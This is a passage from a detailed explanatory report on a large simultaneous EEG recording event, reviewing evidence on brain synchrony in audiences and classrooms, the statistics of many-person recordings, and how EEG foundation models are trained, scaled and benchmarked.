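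| Compared with inter-subject correlation | Viewers | Items | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about each scene | 16 | 190 scenes | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Television audience | 16 | 86 minutes | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.71 |
| Public's ratings of adverts | 12 | 20 adverts | 0.81 | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| Viewers' own ratings of the same adverts | 12 | 20 adverts | 0.51 | −0.14 to 0.78 |

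The viewers' brain signals matched the public's ratings better than they matched the viewers' own. Dmochowski and colleagues suggest that inter-subject correlation reflects what most people have in common, while a person's rating also depends on individual taste. Averaging thousands of ratings removes much of that variation.

"Predicted" overstates the first two results, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula that converts brain similarity into tweets or audience size on the same broadcast. Tweets and audience figures also measure interest rather than liking, since people tweet about scenes they hate.

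The advert result is also uncertain. Bridwell, Roth and colleagues (2015) could tell which clip people had watched from the similarity of their brain responses, but found no relation between that similarity and how much people liked the clip (*Cortical Response Similarities Predict which Audiovisual Clips Individuals Viewed*). Adverts that hold attention may often be popular, but asking people would be a better way for a company to find out whether they liked its advert.

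### Brightness, attention and the classroom

Much of the similarity between film viewers' EEGs comes from the picture getting brighter and darker. Poulsen and colleagues measured how much the brightness changed from frame to frame in a suspenseful Alfred Hitchcock film. For people watching it alone for the first time, these changes correlated at 0.71 with inter-subject correlation over time, accounting for about half its variation. Changing slides and flashing stage lights at a launch would have the same effect.

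To separate the effect of brightness from that of interest, the researchers cut the film into short scenes and showed them to another group in random order. These viewers saw the same shots but could not follow the story. Their brain signals still responded to changes in brightness, but the same change produced less similarity between viewers. A coherent story seems to make people pay closer attention, which strengthens an ordinary visual response. This is good evidence that group EEG can track attention. Poulsen and colleagues lost nine of their 42 recordings to unstable wireless connections.

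In *Brain-to-Brain Synchrony Tracks Real-World Dynamic Group Interactions in the Classroom* (2017), Dikker, Wan and colleagues followed 12 pupils at a New York secondary school through 11 biology classes. The pupils wore cheap wireless headsets while they watched videos, held discussions, and listened to the teacher lecture or read aloud. For each pair of pupils, the researchers measured coherence, which is how consistently two signals match at each frequency, and added up the values from 1 to 20 Hz.

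The pupils' signals were more alike during videos and discussions, which they also preferred. Across pupils and types of lesson, similarity to the rest of the class correlated with the ratings pupils gave at the end of the semester (r = 0.61). But these ratings did not significantly predict similarity once the researchers accounted for the type of lesson, and ratings from individual days did not correlate with the group's similarity. The signals of a pupil who liked lectures more than the others did were therefore not detectably more similar to the class's during lectures. Pupils' reports of how focused they were did predict similarity within the same type of lesson, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.03).

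Before each class, some pairs of pupils looked into each other's eyes for two minutes. During the class, their EEG signals were more alike than those of pairs who had not done this. Both kinds of pair sat side by side, so a shared view or nearby noise is unlikely to explain the difference. Among the pairs who had made eye contact, those who felt closer to each other also had more similar signals, with a correlation of 0.53. The difference between this correlation and the one in the other pairs fell just short of statistical significance.

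Dikker and colleagues think shared attention is the likely cause. In a commentary in *Cognitive Neuroscience*, Bhattacharya (2017) calls the study a proof of concept and points out that it reveals little about which brain regions or rhythms were involved. The study also followed only one class. Recording eleven lessons makes the results for those pupils more reliable but doesn't show how pupils at another school would compare.

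### Learning and agreement

Later studies tested learning directly. The review *Learning from others is good, with others is better* describes a study in which Davidesco and colleagues recorded four students and their teacher in a science class. The similarity of alpha activity between people predicted the students' test scores immediately after the class and a week later, but alpha activity within individual brains did not. The moments when people's signals were most alike also predicted which facts the students would remember.

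According to *Applying interpersonal neuroscience for understanding classroom learning in students with ADHD*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies found an average correlation of 0.44 between brain similarity and learning. A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in learning. The true correlation may be lower if researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found nothing.

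People who learn alone show a similar relationship. *Rhythms of interaction* (Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people coordinate, cites a study of more than 100 young adults who watched educational videos alone. Those whose EEG was more like the others' learned more. The simplest explanation is that attentive people follow the same lesson in similar ways and remember more of it. A teacher could use this measure without knowing whether the pupils had influenced one another, but a short quiz would measure learning more directly.

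*Exploring Neural Evidence of Attention in Classroom Environments*, a 2025 review, found 16 studies that had recorded brain activity in classrooms, five of them from mainland China or Taiwan. Another review, *Neuroecology and educational equity*, describes a study in which students with higher maths scores had stronger neural links to all their classmates, while those with higher scores in Chinese had stronger links to the top students. The reason for this difference is unclear, and the pattern needs to be found in other classes before anyone relies on it. In Hong Kong, researchers recorded 28 pupils during music and meditation for *Interbrain synchronization in classroom during high-entropy music listening and meditation* (2025). Each pupil had one electrode on the left of the forehead, where blinks produce large signals.

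There is less evidence on consensus. Hamilton and colleagues cite studies in which people who interpreted a film in the same way had more similar brain activity, even though they watched it alone. But *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* (2026) cautions that two people's brain activity can align while their emotions diverge. To claim that EEG measures consensus, NeuroDance would need to show that the system can distinguish people who agree from people who disagree when both groups are equally attentive.

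### Live audiences

The closest published comparison with July's event is a study of contemporary dance in London. Rai, Lee and colleagues recorded 59 spectators over three performances, up to 23 at once, using 32 channels per person (*Delta-band audience brain synchrony tracks engagement with live and recorded dance*, 2025). The spectators' brain signals were most clearly similar in the delta band, from 1 to 4 Hz. The similarity was highest when the dancers looked and smiled directly at individual members of the audience, which was also the scene spectators most often remembered. People who watched a video of the performance alone in a laboratory had less similar signals.

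The researchers also compared the performances with recordings made beforehand, while the spectators were resting. In the third performance, nine of 21 sections produced more similarity than rest. In the second, only one section did, and in the first, the resting recordings were more alike than those from any section of the dance. Rai and colleagues note that these differences match differences in data quality and synchronisation between the performances. Slow movements of the head and eyes also produce voltages in the delta range, so they may have contributed to the signal at the most striking moment, when a dancer makes people turn and smile. A data-streaming fault destroyed all the EEG from a follow-up group screening.

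Tsinghua University's theatre recordings in 2025 led to a similar conclusion. Li Zexuan, a doctoral researcher on the team, told CGTN that live performances trigger stronger "brain resonance" linked to emotional immersion. CGTN's report gives no statistics and does not describe how the team measured resonance, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or whether brighter lights and louder sound could explain it.

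Researchers can study the effect of live performance without recording an audience together. Asthagiri and Loui (2026), in *From lab to concert hall*, had 21 trained musicians listen to Bach in a concert hall, sometimes played by a violinist on stage and sometimes through loudspeakers. The recordings were of the same violinist in the same hall, played at matched volume, and the listeners kept their eyes closed. The researchers calculated the PLV between each listener's EEG and the music, rather than between listeners. It was higher for live music at frequencies that matched the rhythm, and listeners enjoyed the live pieces more. However, loudspeakers change the texture of the sound, and Asthagiri and Loui could not fully separate this effect from that of live performance.

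NeuroDance's set-up would be well suited to comparing an audience in a hall with one online. A 2026 study, *Live music enhances self-reported audience immersion and physiological synchrony compared to live-streaming*, made such a comparison with bodily signals. To do the same with EEG, the company would have to use the same devices in both places and give both audiences similar light and sound, because any difference in the recordings might otherwise come only from something like screen size.

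### Testing whether people affect each other

Holroyd argued in 2022 that brain signals may match simply because people respond to the same surroundings. Researchers can test this by shuffling the pairs. If 50 pairs do the same puzzle, for example, researchers can calculate how similar the signals are within each pair, then match everyone with a stranger from another pair and calculate it again. If real partners' signals are more alike than strangers' signals, something within the pair matters; otherwise, the puzzle explains the similarity.

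Similar brain activity in people recorded together may still have an ordinary cause. They hear the same cough and move at the same time. One may also simply copy the other, which would be an influence but hardly shared understanding. Recording sound and movement can rule out some of these explanations. In *Learning with others* (2025), a study of teachers and learners, the similarity of brain activity depended on whether the two looked at each other and attended to the same thing, and a camera alone could record much of that behaviour.

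Timing also helps to distinguish between the explanations. According to Hamilton and colleagues, people need about 600 milliseconds to respond to something unexpected, so two people who coordinate more closely than that are probably predicting each other's actions or following a common signal. Simple reactions are enough to explain coordination over several seconds. Hamilton and colleagues argue that the stronger and more useful effects often occur at these slower timescales, which would not require the millisecond alignment described in NeuroDance's announcement.

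Researchers can also change brain activity directly by placing electrodes on two people's heads and applying weak alternating currents at the same frequency. If similar brain rhythms help people learn, making two people's rhythms more alike should improve learning. *Applying interpersonal neuroscience* describes one experiment in which this stimulation helped people learn the intonation of a song, and another in which it helped partners in a communication game develop more similar concepts. The review calls this evidence preliminary. The current might also have helped each brain separately, so a good control would give both people the same amount of stimulation but at different frequencies.

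### What a thousand people change

The 16 classroom studies in *Exploring Neural Evidence of Attention* recorded 255 people in total. NeuroDance recorded about four times as many in one session. A thousand people form

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.

A thousand people form about 500,000 pairs. If none of these pairs had any connection and researchers tested each one at the usual 5 per cent level, about 25,000 would pass by chance. A map of China with lines joining those pairs would appear to show brains connecting across the country.

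A stricter threshold can remove most of these false results. Dividing 5 per cent by the number of pairs gives a threshold of about one in ten million. But this protects only against chance results. If everybody heard the same applause, thousands of pairs might pass even the strict test, for the reason Burgess found, and a larger crowd would make the misleading result look more certain.

The pairs are also not independent, because each person belongs to 999 of them. One inattentive person or loose reference electrode lowers the correlation in all of that person's pairs. Suppose people's tendency to be similar to others varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each pair also varies on its own with a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating the 499,500 pairs as independent would give a standard error (the typical error in the group's average) of about 0.00008. The correct figure is about 0.0013,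 or 16 times as large, because it depends mainly on the number of people.

A large crowd helps researchers estimate the shared response. They can compare each viewer with the average of everyone else, in which most of the noise has cancelled out, instead of with one other viewer. The table gives the expected correlation between one person and that average, using the earlier example of a 2 µV shared response.

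| Other people in the average | 10 µV of noise per person | 5 µV of noise per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 99 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 999 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Expanding a group from 12 people to 100 usefully raises the correlation between one person's recording and the group average. Adding another 900 people barely raises it further, because the noise in that one person's recording remains. Halving that noise roughly doubles the correlation, and 12 people with the cleaner recordings give a higher correlation than a thousand with the noisier ones. Better electrodes and more channels would remove some of the noise. Averaging four viewings of the same film would halve it, if people responded the same way each time.

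Large groups are much more valuable for studying differences between people. If a study of 12 pupils found a correlation of 0.44 between brain similarity and learning, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.18 to 0.81, so there might be no relationship at all. With a thousand pupils, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.49. Researchers could then check whether the relationship was equally strong in different age groups, or whether it disappeared after they accounted for sleep and previous knowledge. They would have to collect that information and test everyone's learning on the same day.

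Extra viewers help less when the question is about films or adverts. In the Super Bowl experiment, the wide interval of 0.50 to 0.92 came largely from having only 20 adverts. Showing 200 adverts to a few dozen people would reduce that uncertainty more than showing the same 20 to a thousand. Similarly, a product launch is a single event, however many people attend. Rai and colleagues studied three performances of the same dance and got noticeably different results, which a single performance would not have shown.

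For studying communication, the number of separate groups matters most. NeuroDance could divide a thousand people into 250 groups of four, with each group's members in different cities, and give every group the same problem to discuss over a video link. This would produce 1,500 pairs of people who had worked together. The other 498,000 pairs, who had worked on the same problem at the same time but never spoken to each other, would make a good control.

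## Training AI models on large amounts of EEG

NeuroDance's team expected one session to produce a thousand person-hours of EEG (a person-hour is one hour of recording from one person). That would be about 1 per cent of the largest collections on which researchers trained AI models in 2026. An EEG foundation model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of mostly unlabelled EEG and that researchers then adapt to particular tasks. These models improve slowly with more data, and the variety of the recordings seems to matter at least as much as the number of hours.

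### Learning by filling in gaps

A network that detects seizures or sleep stages normally learns from examples labelled by experts, which are slow and expensive to produce. Pretraining needs no labels, because the network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 55 EEG foundation models in *EEG-FM-Compass* and found that most learn this way.

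*REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) introduced one widely tested model. *EEGDash Corpus* (Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme, 2026) describes its training in detail. For a ten-second segment from an eight-channel headset that stores 250 values a second, software first recalculates the signal at 200 values a second, which gives 2,000 values per channel. It then cuts each channel into one-second patches, starting a new patch every 0.9 seconds. This produces 11 slightly overlapping patches per channel, or 88 in total.

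The network multiplies the 200 values in each patch by a table of adjustable numbers (some of its parameters) to produce a vector of 512 numbers. It also needs to know where and when the patch came from. *Temporal Feature Extractors in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a simple way to encode this. An electrode's place on the head corresponds to two angles, θ around the head and φ down from the top, which become

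[sin(ωθ), cos(ωθ), sin(ωφ), cos(ωφ)]

for several values of ω. A similar code gives the patch's place in time, and the network adds both codes to the patch's vector. REVE uses the electrodes' coordinates for the same purpose, so it can accept a headset with an unfamiliar layout.

Training hides 55 per cent of the patches, here 48 of the 88, in blocks that cover neighbouring electrodes and moments. If the hidden patches were scattered, the network could copy most of each one from the next electrode. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then processes the 40 visible patches. In each layer it updates a patch's vector with a weighted sum of information from the others,

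Σ αᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the information from patch i and αᵢ is its weight. 何, 高 and colleagues (2025), in *脑电大模型研究进展综述*, explain that the weights depend on how closely the patches are related, which the network learns to judge. To reconstruct a hidden second at the back of the head, it might give most weight to the same electrode a few seconds earlier and to electrodes on the other side.

The network's error, or loss, is the squared difference between the reconstruction X̂ and the true signal X, added up over the hidden patches M:

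L = ‖X̂_M − X_M‖².

Suppose four of the hidden values, in standard deviations from the channel's average, are those in the first row below.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True signal | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | |
| Guessing zero every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| A better reconstruction | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

After each batch of segments, software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Shahi and colleagues retrained the 69-million-parameter version of REVE on 14,075 hours of EEG, going through the data 17 times. One run took 23.5 hours on 16 graphics processors, so computing power is not the main obstacle for a model of this size.

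To adapt the network to a task, researchers replace the part that reconstructs patches with a small classifier and train on labelled examples, such as recordings of people with their eyes open or closed. In linear probing, they train only the classifier. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, which usually works better but takes more computing.

### What the network should predict

Reconstruction rewards the network for predicting whatever makes up most of the signal. In the earlier example of a 2 µV response in 10 µV of other activity, the response accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance. The network can lower its loss much more by predicting the rest, which includes ordinary brain rhythms, blinks and mains hum. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) makes this objection to reconstruction in general.

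Researchers have also trained models to predict other targets. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, introduced LaBraM, an early model of this kind from Shanghai. They first trained a separate network to sort patches into a limited set of codes, then trained LaBraM to predict the codes of hidden patches. The model therefore only has to pick the right code, without reproducing every wiggle in the signal. *SpecBraM* (2026) compares reconstructing the waveform with predicting the strength of each frequency band. According to *CABrain* (2026), some models predict the next stretch of a recording from the previous one, or learn which segments belong together, but reconstruction dominates.

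CBraMod (2025) and CSBrain (2025), two well-known Chinese models, both reconstruct hidden patches of the EEG signal. They differ mainly in how they combine information. CBraMod handles relations across time and across electrodes separately, while CSBrain first groups the signal over several lengths of time and by brain region, as *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) explains.

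The choice of training target can make a large difference. In *EEG-JEPA* (2026), a network learned to predict an abstract summary of the hidden patches, which a slowly updated copy of the network produced from the complete recording. Average balanced accuracy over 14 tasks was 50.42 per cent, compared with 40.49 per cent for CBraMod-style reconstruction with the same data, main network and training time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the categories, so always choosing the most common one gives no advantage. The network stayed frozen in both cases, so the gain may be smaller after full fine-tuning.

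### Why recordings are hard to combine

Two EEG recordings may differ in their electrodes, sampling rates, references and units, whereas text from two websites uses the same alphabet. Models also differ in the input scale they require. To compare models on the same recordings, *SpecBraM* had to supply the data to CBraMod and LaBraM in units of 100 microvolts, and to an older model, BIOT, in proportion to each recording's own large values.

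In *LaBraM at Scale*, Pan, Yin and colleagues (2026) clearly describe the cleaning that a mixed collection needs. They resampled every recording to 200 values a second, removed slow drift below 0.5 Hz and matched the electrode names to a shared list. They rescaled each channel to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and dropped channels that were constant or had too many missing values. Because 64 channels produce more patches than 16, they cut the recordings into windows of 4 to 16 seconds to keep the number of patches similar. They discarded about 14 per cent of the initial 41.6 million windows for severe signal faults.

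Some differences between recordings remain after this processing. Rescaling makes strong and weak signals from different headsets comparable, but it also removes any information in the absolute size of a person's brain waves. Raising a low sampling rate cannot restore fast activity that the device never stored. Matching electrode names doesn't correct for different references, and the REVE recipe leaves the original references unchanged, so the network has to handle the variation. Differences in electrode layout may be easier to handle. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that a fixed conversion between layouts is often good enough.

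The tasks also differ. One laboratory asks people to imagine moving a hand, another plays them stories, and a hospital records patients who are asleep or unconscious. Pretraining can use all of these recordings, but labels from one task are useless for another.

### How large the training sets are

The table's hours for LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE come from Shahi and colleagues, and the figure for Gram, a 2026 model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Ruijin Hospital, comes from 中金在线. More than half of Gram's data, about 3,900 hours, came from the hospital. Pan and colleagues built the Quark, Atom and Molecule collections to train larger versions of LaBraM. A dash marks a missing figure.

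| Training set | Person-hours | People | Channels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroDance, July 2026 | about 1,000 (expected) | about 1,000 | probably 8 on the portable models | one product launch |
| LaBraM (2024) | about 2,500 | – | mixed | about 20 datasets |
| Gram (2026) | about 7,000 | – | – | 15 datasets, over half from one hospital |
| CBraMod (2025) | over 9,000 | – | 19 | one hospital archive |
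| EEGDash corpus (2026) | 14,075 | 7,272 | 112 on average | 77 public datasets |
| Quark (2026) | 25,067 | – | mixed | 9 datasets, mostly one hospital archive |
| Atom (2026) | 49,628 | – | mixed | 521 datasets |
| REVE (2025) | 61,415 | about 25,000 | about 32 on average | 92 datasets, mostly from hospitals |
| Molecule (2026) | 79,910 | – | mixed | 505 datasets, much of it intensive care |

These totals overlap heavily, so adding the rows together would count many patients several times. The archive of Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia supplied over 22,000 hours to each of Pan and colleagues' three collections, and it is also in REVE. The July recordings would presumably be new to all the models.

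NeuroDance's data look larger or smaller depending on the unit. Compared with the EEGDash corpus, the event would have 14 per cent as many people and 7 per cent as many hours. But a model like REVE learns from patches, and eight channels give few of them. A thousand hours would produce

1,000 × 3,600 × 1.1 × 8 ≈ 32 million patches,

about 0.5 per cent of the corpus's 6.2 billion. (The factor of 1.1 accounts for the overlap.) Patches from neighbouring electrodes are partly redundant, so this figure undervalues the event. Counting hours overvalues it, particularly if only 300 to 550 of them are clean.

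### Do more hours help?

In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the same REVE network on six amounts of data, from 600 to 30,000 hours of EEG, then fine-tuned each version on the same tasks. The 50-fold increase in data raised average performance by 6.69 percentage points on people who had also supplied training examples for the task, and by 4.22 points on people new to the task.

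A fiftyfold increase in data is 5.6 doublings, so performance on new people rose by an average of about 0.75 points per doubling. If that rate held throughout, adding a thousand hours to an existing 600 would raise performance by about 1 point, while adding them to 30,000 hours would raise it by 0.04 points, too little to detect. The event's data would therefore be more valuable to a company that had little EEG of its own than to a laboratory already using the public archives.

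Other studies found similar diminishing returns. *CoMET* (2025) fitted logarithmic curves to results on two tasks, where doubling the data added 0.9 and 1.6 points. *CodeBrain* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that gains shrank as the data grew from 1,000 to 9,000 hours.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of the training data can matter more than the number of hours recorded. The table shows average balanced accuracy across 23 tasks after full fine-tuning, for a network with 5.8 million parameters and one with 46 million.

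| Training data | Hours | Datasets | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 25,067 | 9 | 52.91% | 53.50% |
| A tenth of Atom | about 5,000 | up to 521 | 54.54% | 54.98% |
| Half of Atom | about 24,800 | up to 521 | 56.00% | 57.15% |
| All of Atom | 49,628 | 521 | 54.74% | 57.07% |
| All of Molecule | 79,910 | 505 | 55.34% | 56.70% |

Training on a tenth of Atom gave better results than training on five times as many hours from Quark, whose recordings came mostly from one hospital. The collections also differed in signal preparation and training settings, so Atom's greater variety may not explain the whole gap. Molecule had 61 per cent more hours than Atom, but most of the increase came from intensive-care patients, many of them recorded after a cardiac arrest. The extra data improved the small network's results slightly and did not improve the larger network's.

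The small network did worse with all of Atom than with half. Pan and colleagues estimate that the most useful amount of data is about 22,000 hours for the small network and 40,000 for the larger one. By their formula, a network of REVE's size would stop improving at about 45,000 hours, which may be why Chen and colleagues saw steady improvement up to 30,000. The estimates are rough because they rest on 12 results and the versions with more data also went through more training steps. Longer training can itself reduce accuracy. One network's accuracy fell from 59.05 to 57.07 per cent over 20 further passes through the data, even as it became better at predicting hidden patches.

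Shahi and colleagues retrained REVE using only data that anyone may share, a quarter of the original hours. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, the frozen network averaged 0.331 over seven tasks, against 0.333 for the published model and 0.200 for a network with no training. After fine-tuning, the retrained model scored 0.273. The published score was 0.325, but only 0.301 when Shahi and colleagues tested the published model themselves. Leaving out the other 47,000 hours made no visible difference to the frozen network and perhaps a small one after fine-tuning. Even 0.333 is modest, equivalent to 67 per cent correct when choosing between two options.

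### More people or more time with each?

Recording a thousand people for an hour each gives the same number of person-hours as recording ten people for a hundred hours each. The Penn Electrophysiology of Encoding and Retrieval Study, a memory project that supplies 65 per cent of the hours in the EEGDash corpus, recorded 364 people for an average of 25 hours each. NeuroDance recorded more people for less time each.

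In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on four labelled datasets, varying the number of people and the amount of data from each, and tested them on new people. When there was little data in total, taking it from only a few people could worsen results. On a task of imagined movement, 360 examples gave worse results when they came from five people (72 each) than from twelve (30 each). With more data in total, how it was divided among people made little difference.

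They recommend recruiting many people and recording each one briefly. About two minutes per person was enough for the imagined-movement task, and about four minutes for telling normal from abnormal hospital recordings, but sleep staging needed around three hours. These results come from labelled tasks, so they may not carry over to pretraining. They also cite a study of decoding images from brain signals in which the amount of data per person seemed to matter more than the number of people.

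On this evidence, recording a thousand people briefly is a sensible design. Ten minutes from each person might be nearly as useful as an hour, if what everyone did during the recording produced useful training data.

### Do larger models help?

Larger networks often do better when everything else stays the same. *CoMET*'s fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters add 2 to 3 points on two tasks, and those in *PRiSE-EEG* (2026) imply 1.4 to 2.3 points on two others. When Pan and colleagues made the network 63 times as large, scores rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points after fine-tuning, but the gains were inconsistent when the network was frozen.

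The relationship disappears in comparisons between different groups' models. Chen and colleagues found no steady improvement with size among the models they tested, and the smaller version of REVE beat the larger one on some sets of tasks. 何 and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that performance rises with size, but they compared scores that each model's developers had reported on different tasks. Chen and colleagues' result is more convincing because they tested the models on the same data.

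### Comparisons with small networks

A foundation model is worth the effort only if it beats a small network trained from scratch on the same task. Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that it usually does, though often not by much.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 30 foundation models and 25 task-specific ones, 57 tasks | foundation models ahead on most tasks |
| *NeuralBench* | foundation and task-specific models, 36 tasks | foundation models ranked highest, with some small networks close behind |
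| *LaBraM at Scale* | each model against the better of two small networks, 23 tasks | original LaBraM won 10 tasks, REVE 12, the best new models 16 |

In *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026), one of the small networks that performed well had 150,000 parameters, while REVE had 69 million. A company with one narrow task, such as detecting closed eyes, could reasonably start with the small network, which would also run more easily on a headset.

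Pan and colleagues chose the settings for adapting each model partly by its test scores, which probably makes all the accuracies in *LaBraM at Scale* slightly too high. They also used the benchmark to pick their best-scoring model from several stages of training. This second choice doesn't affect the 16 wins in the table, which come from models at the end of training.

Chen and colleagues found that pretraining helped least when labels were scarcest, although it is often presented as a way to manage with few labels. They compared pretrained networks with identical ones that started from random values. Pretraining added only 0.4 points on average when the networks were trained on 2 per cent of the labelled examples, and 8.2 when they were trained on all of them. NeuroDance would therefore still have to collect labels, even with a thousand hours of unlabelled EEG.

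Aristimunha and colleagues set up the 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, a competition to build models that transfer to new people and new tasks. Entrants used recordings of children and young adults from the Healthy Brain Network, an American research project. They had to predict how quickly people responded in one task, with the help of EEG from other tasks, and a score for behavioural problems in people whose recordings the model had not seen. Both predictions are harder than sorting more recordings of people in the training data into categories the model was trained on, and closer to what a commercial product would have to do.

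### Is disorganised data collection the obstacle?

中金在线 explained that earlier EEG data were hard to pool because devices, tasks and recording standards differed. 何 and colleagues also list the lack of common standards among the field's main problems. A stronger claim would be that EEG models have stopped improving only because nobody has organised large-scale data collection.

Over 80 per cent of the hours of EEG used to train REVE come from four hospital archives, whose terms forbid researchers to pass the data on, so other groups have to apply for access and repeat the cleaning. Public datasets come in different formats with different licences. A single organisation that recorded everyone with the same device, documented every session and shared the data would save researchers a lot of work.

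But the models are still improving. Pan and colleagues' best models beat small networks on four more tasks than REVE did, and Chen and colleagues' results were still rising at 30,000 hours. Mixing sources doesn't appear to make models worse, since the 521 datasets in Atom didn't produce worse models than the nine in Quark.

Three other problems would remain even if everyone wore the same headset. First, the signal would still contain much more background than response. Better electrodes would reduce some of the noise, but the rest comes from the brain. Second, people would still respond differently under the same experimental conditions, and one person's signals would still shift from one recording to the next, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Model-Driven Paradigms in Brain-Computer Interface Encoding and Decoding*. Third, somebody would still have to label the data.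 The recording schedule is enough to label some things, such as whether a person's eyes are open, but labels for fatigue or emotion depend on a questionnaire or a judgement that may be wrong.

*EEG-JEPA* gained almost 10 points by changing the training target, which also suggests that existing data contain information that older methods missed. The gain is not directly comparable with the 4 to 7 points that Chen and colleagues got from 50 times as much data, because it came from frozen networks on a different set of tasks. But it makes it unlikely that lack of organisation is the only cause.

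NeuroDance could test the argument with its own equipment. It could train one model on a thousand hours of EEG from a single type of headset and another on a thousand hours from many types, using the same tasks and the same number of people. Testing both models on new people, with a device that neither was trained on, would show whether standardisation improves the model or only reduces the work of cleaning the data.

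### What simultaneity adds

Pretraining by reconstruction does not use the fact that the recordings were made at the same time. Software cuts each person's recording into windows, shuffles them and processes each one separately, so the model would have learned in the same way if the same people had worn the same headsets on different days.

Another kind of training could use the shared experience. Wu and colleagues describe two methods that train a network to produce similar vectors for different people's responses to the same moment of a film or story. This pushes the network to ignore individual differences and keep what the responses have in common. A thousand people watching one film would provide almost half a million matching pairs at every moment, but, as with inter-subject correlation, they would not have to watch at the same time. Simultaneous recording would be essential only for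 a model of how people respond to one another, such as one that predicts a listener's EEG from a speaker's.

Participants at one event see the same slides and hear the same applause, so their thousand hours of EEG contain much less variety than a thousand hours recorded during different activities. A model could also learn features of that afternoon, such as radio interference in the hall, and so appear to work on new people from the same event. A fair test would need other people, recorded on another day in another place.

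The main benefit of recording a thousand people at once is speed. A laboratory that recorded six people a day would need 167 working days, about eight months, to collect an hour from each of a thousand people. A company that repeated the July session every week with a different programme would have 52,000 hours after a year, close to REVE's total. It would need to find new participants each time or record the same people again.

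### Other ways to collect EEG

Hospitals have the most EEG data because they record patients for their own purposes, sometimes for days. The recordings often come with a diagnosis or a doctor's report, which can serve as a label. But EEG from ill, sedated or unconscious patients is a poor guide to that of an office worker or a driver. Some archives also have little data from each person. One in the EEGDash corpus has 489 hours from 2,413 people, an average of about 12 minutes each.

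Consumer headsets used at home can reach more people at little cost per hour. The 2016 study, for example, recorded 6,029 meditators with four-channel headbands. Owners may also use their headsets for months, which would give a model examples of how one person's signals change. But nobody checks the fit, four channels cover little of the head, and people who buy a meditation headset are not typical of the population.

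The 2026 World Robot Conference took a third approach and made data collection a contest. According to its *脑机大模型数据挑战赛项* (2026), teams of up to five receive the same ten-electrode ear-worn device and recruit their own participants. Each participant sits still for five minutes with eyes closed and five with eyes open. Teams must upload the raw, unfiltered data along with the contact impedances, the device's serial number and proof of consent. Data quality counts for 70 of the 100 points and quantity for 30. The top prize is 20,000 yuan.

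The organisers plan to make the acceptable recordings an open research resource. A team earns the maximum points for participant numbers by recording 100 people, which at ten minutes each gives about 17 hours of data. Collecting a thousand hours would take 60 such teams, but the data would come from 6,000 people. Teams also earn points for recording people again at least a day later, which would help researchers measure how much a person's signals change over time.

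Everyone in the contest does the same simple task, so a model trained on the recordings would learn little beyond resting brain activity. Electrodes around the ears also miss much of the activity at the top of the head. The scoring rewards a clear alpha rhythm that weakens when the eyes open, which gives teams a reason to leave out healthy people with little alpha rhythm. A model trained on the winners' data might then work less well for those people, and a test on similar data would not reveal the problem.

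## What can be read from a person's EEG

Software can recognise the stages of sleep from two channels of EEG, but it cannot reliably tell which of five words a person is saying silently. Attention, fatigue and emotion, which 快科技 mentioned in its coverage after the July event, are harder to recognise than sleep stages but easier than silent words. Published accuracies for these states can be misleading, because a system's score may depend heavily on eye movements, muscle tension or earlier recordings of the person it is tested on.

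### From sleep stages to emotions

*NeuralBench*, Meta researchers' benchmark of 36 tasks, roughly shows the state of the field in May 2026. The table lists the main dataset for each task and the balanced accuracy expected from guessing.

| Target | Categories | Guessing | People | Channels | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stage | 5 | 20% | 78 | 2 | close to the ceiling |
| Seizure | 2 | 50% | 23 | 24 | close to the ceiling |
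| Flickering target | 40 | 2.5% | 34 | 64 | close to the ceiling |
| Imagined movement | 4 | 25% | 62 | 60 | often near guessing on new people |
| Mental workload | 3 | 33% | 29 | 63 | not listed as near the ceiling |
| Emotion | 9 | 11% | 123 | 32 | not listed as near the ceiling |

The things easiest to read from an EEG produce large or regular signals. Deep sleep produces slow waves many times the size of ordinary waking activity, and during a seizure many nerve cells fire together. A flickering light produces a response at a known frequency.

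Some things are hard to detect from EEG even with a lot of data. *NeuralBench* includes 7,662 hours from 994 people for detecting brief arousals from sleep, more than for any other task, and the models still did poorly.

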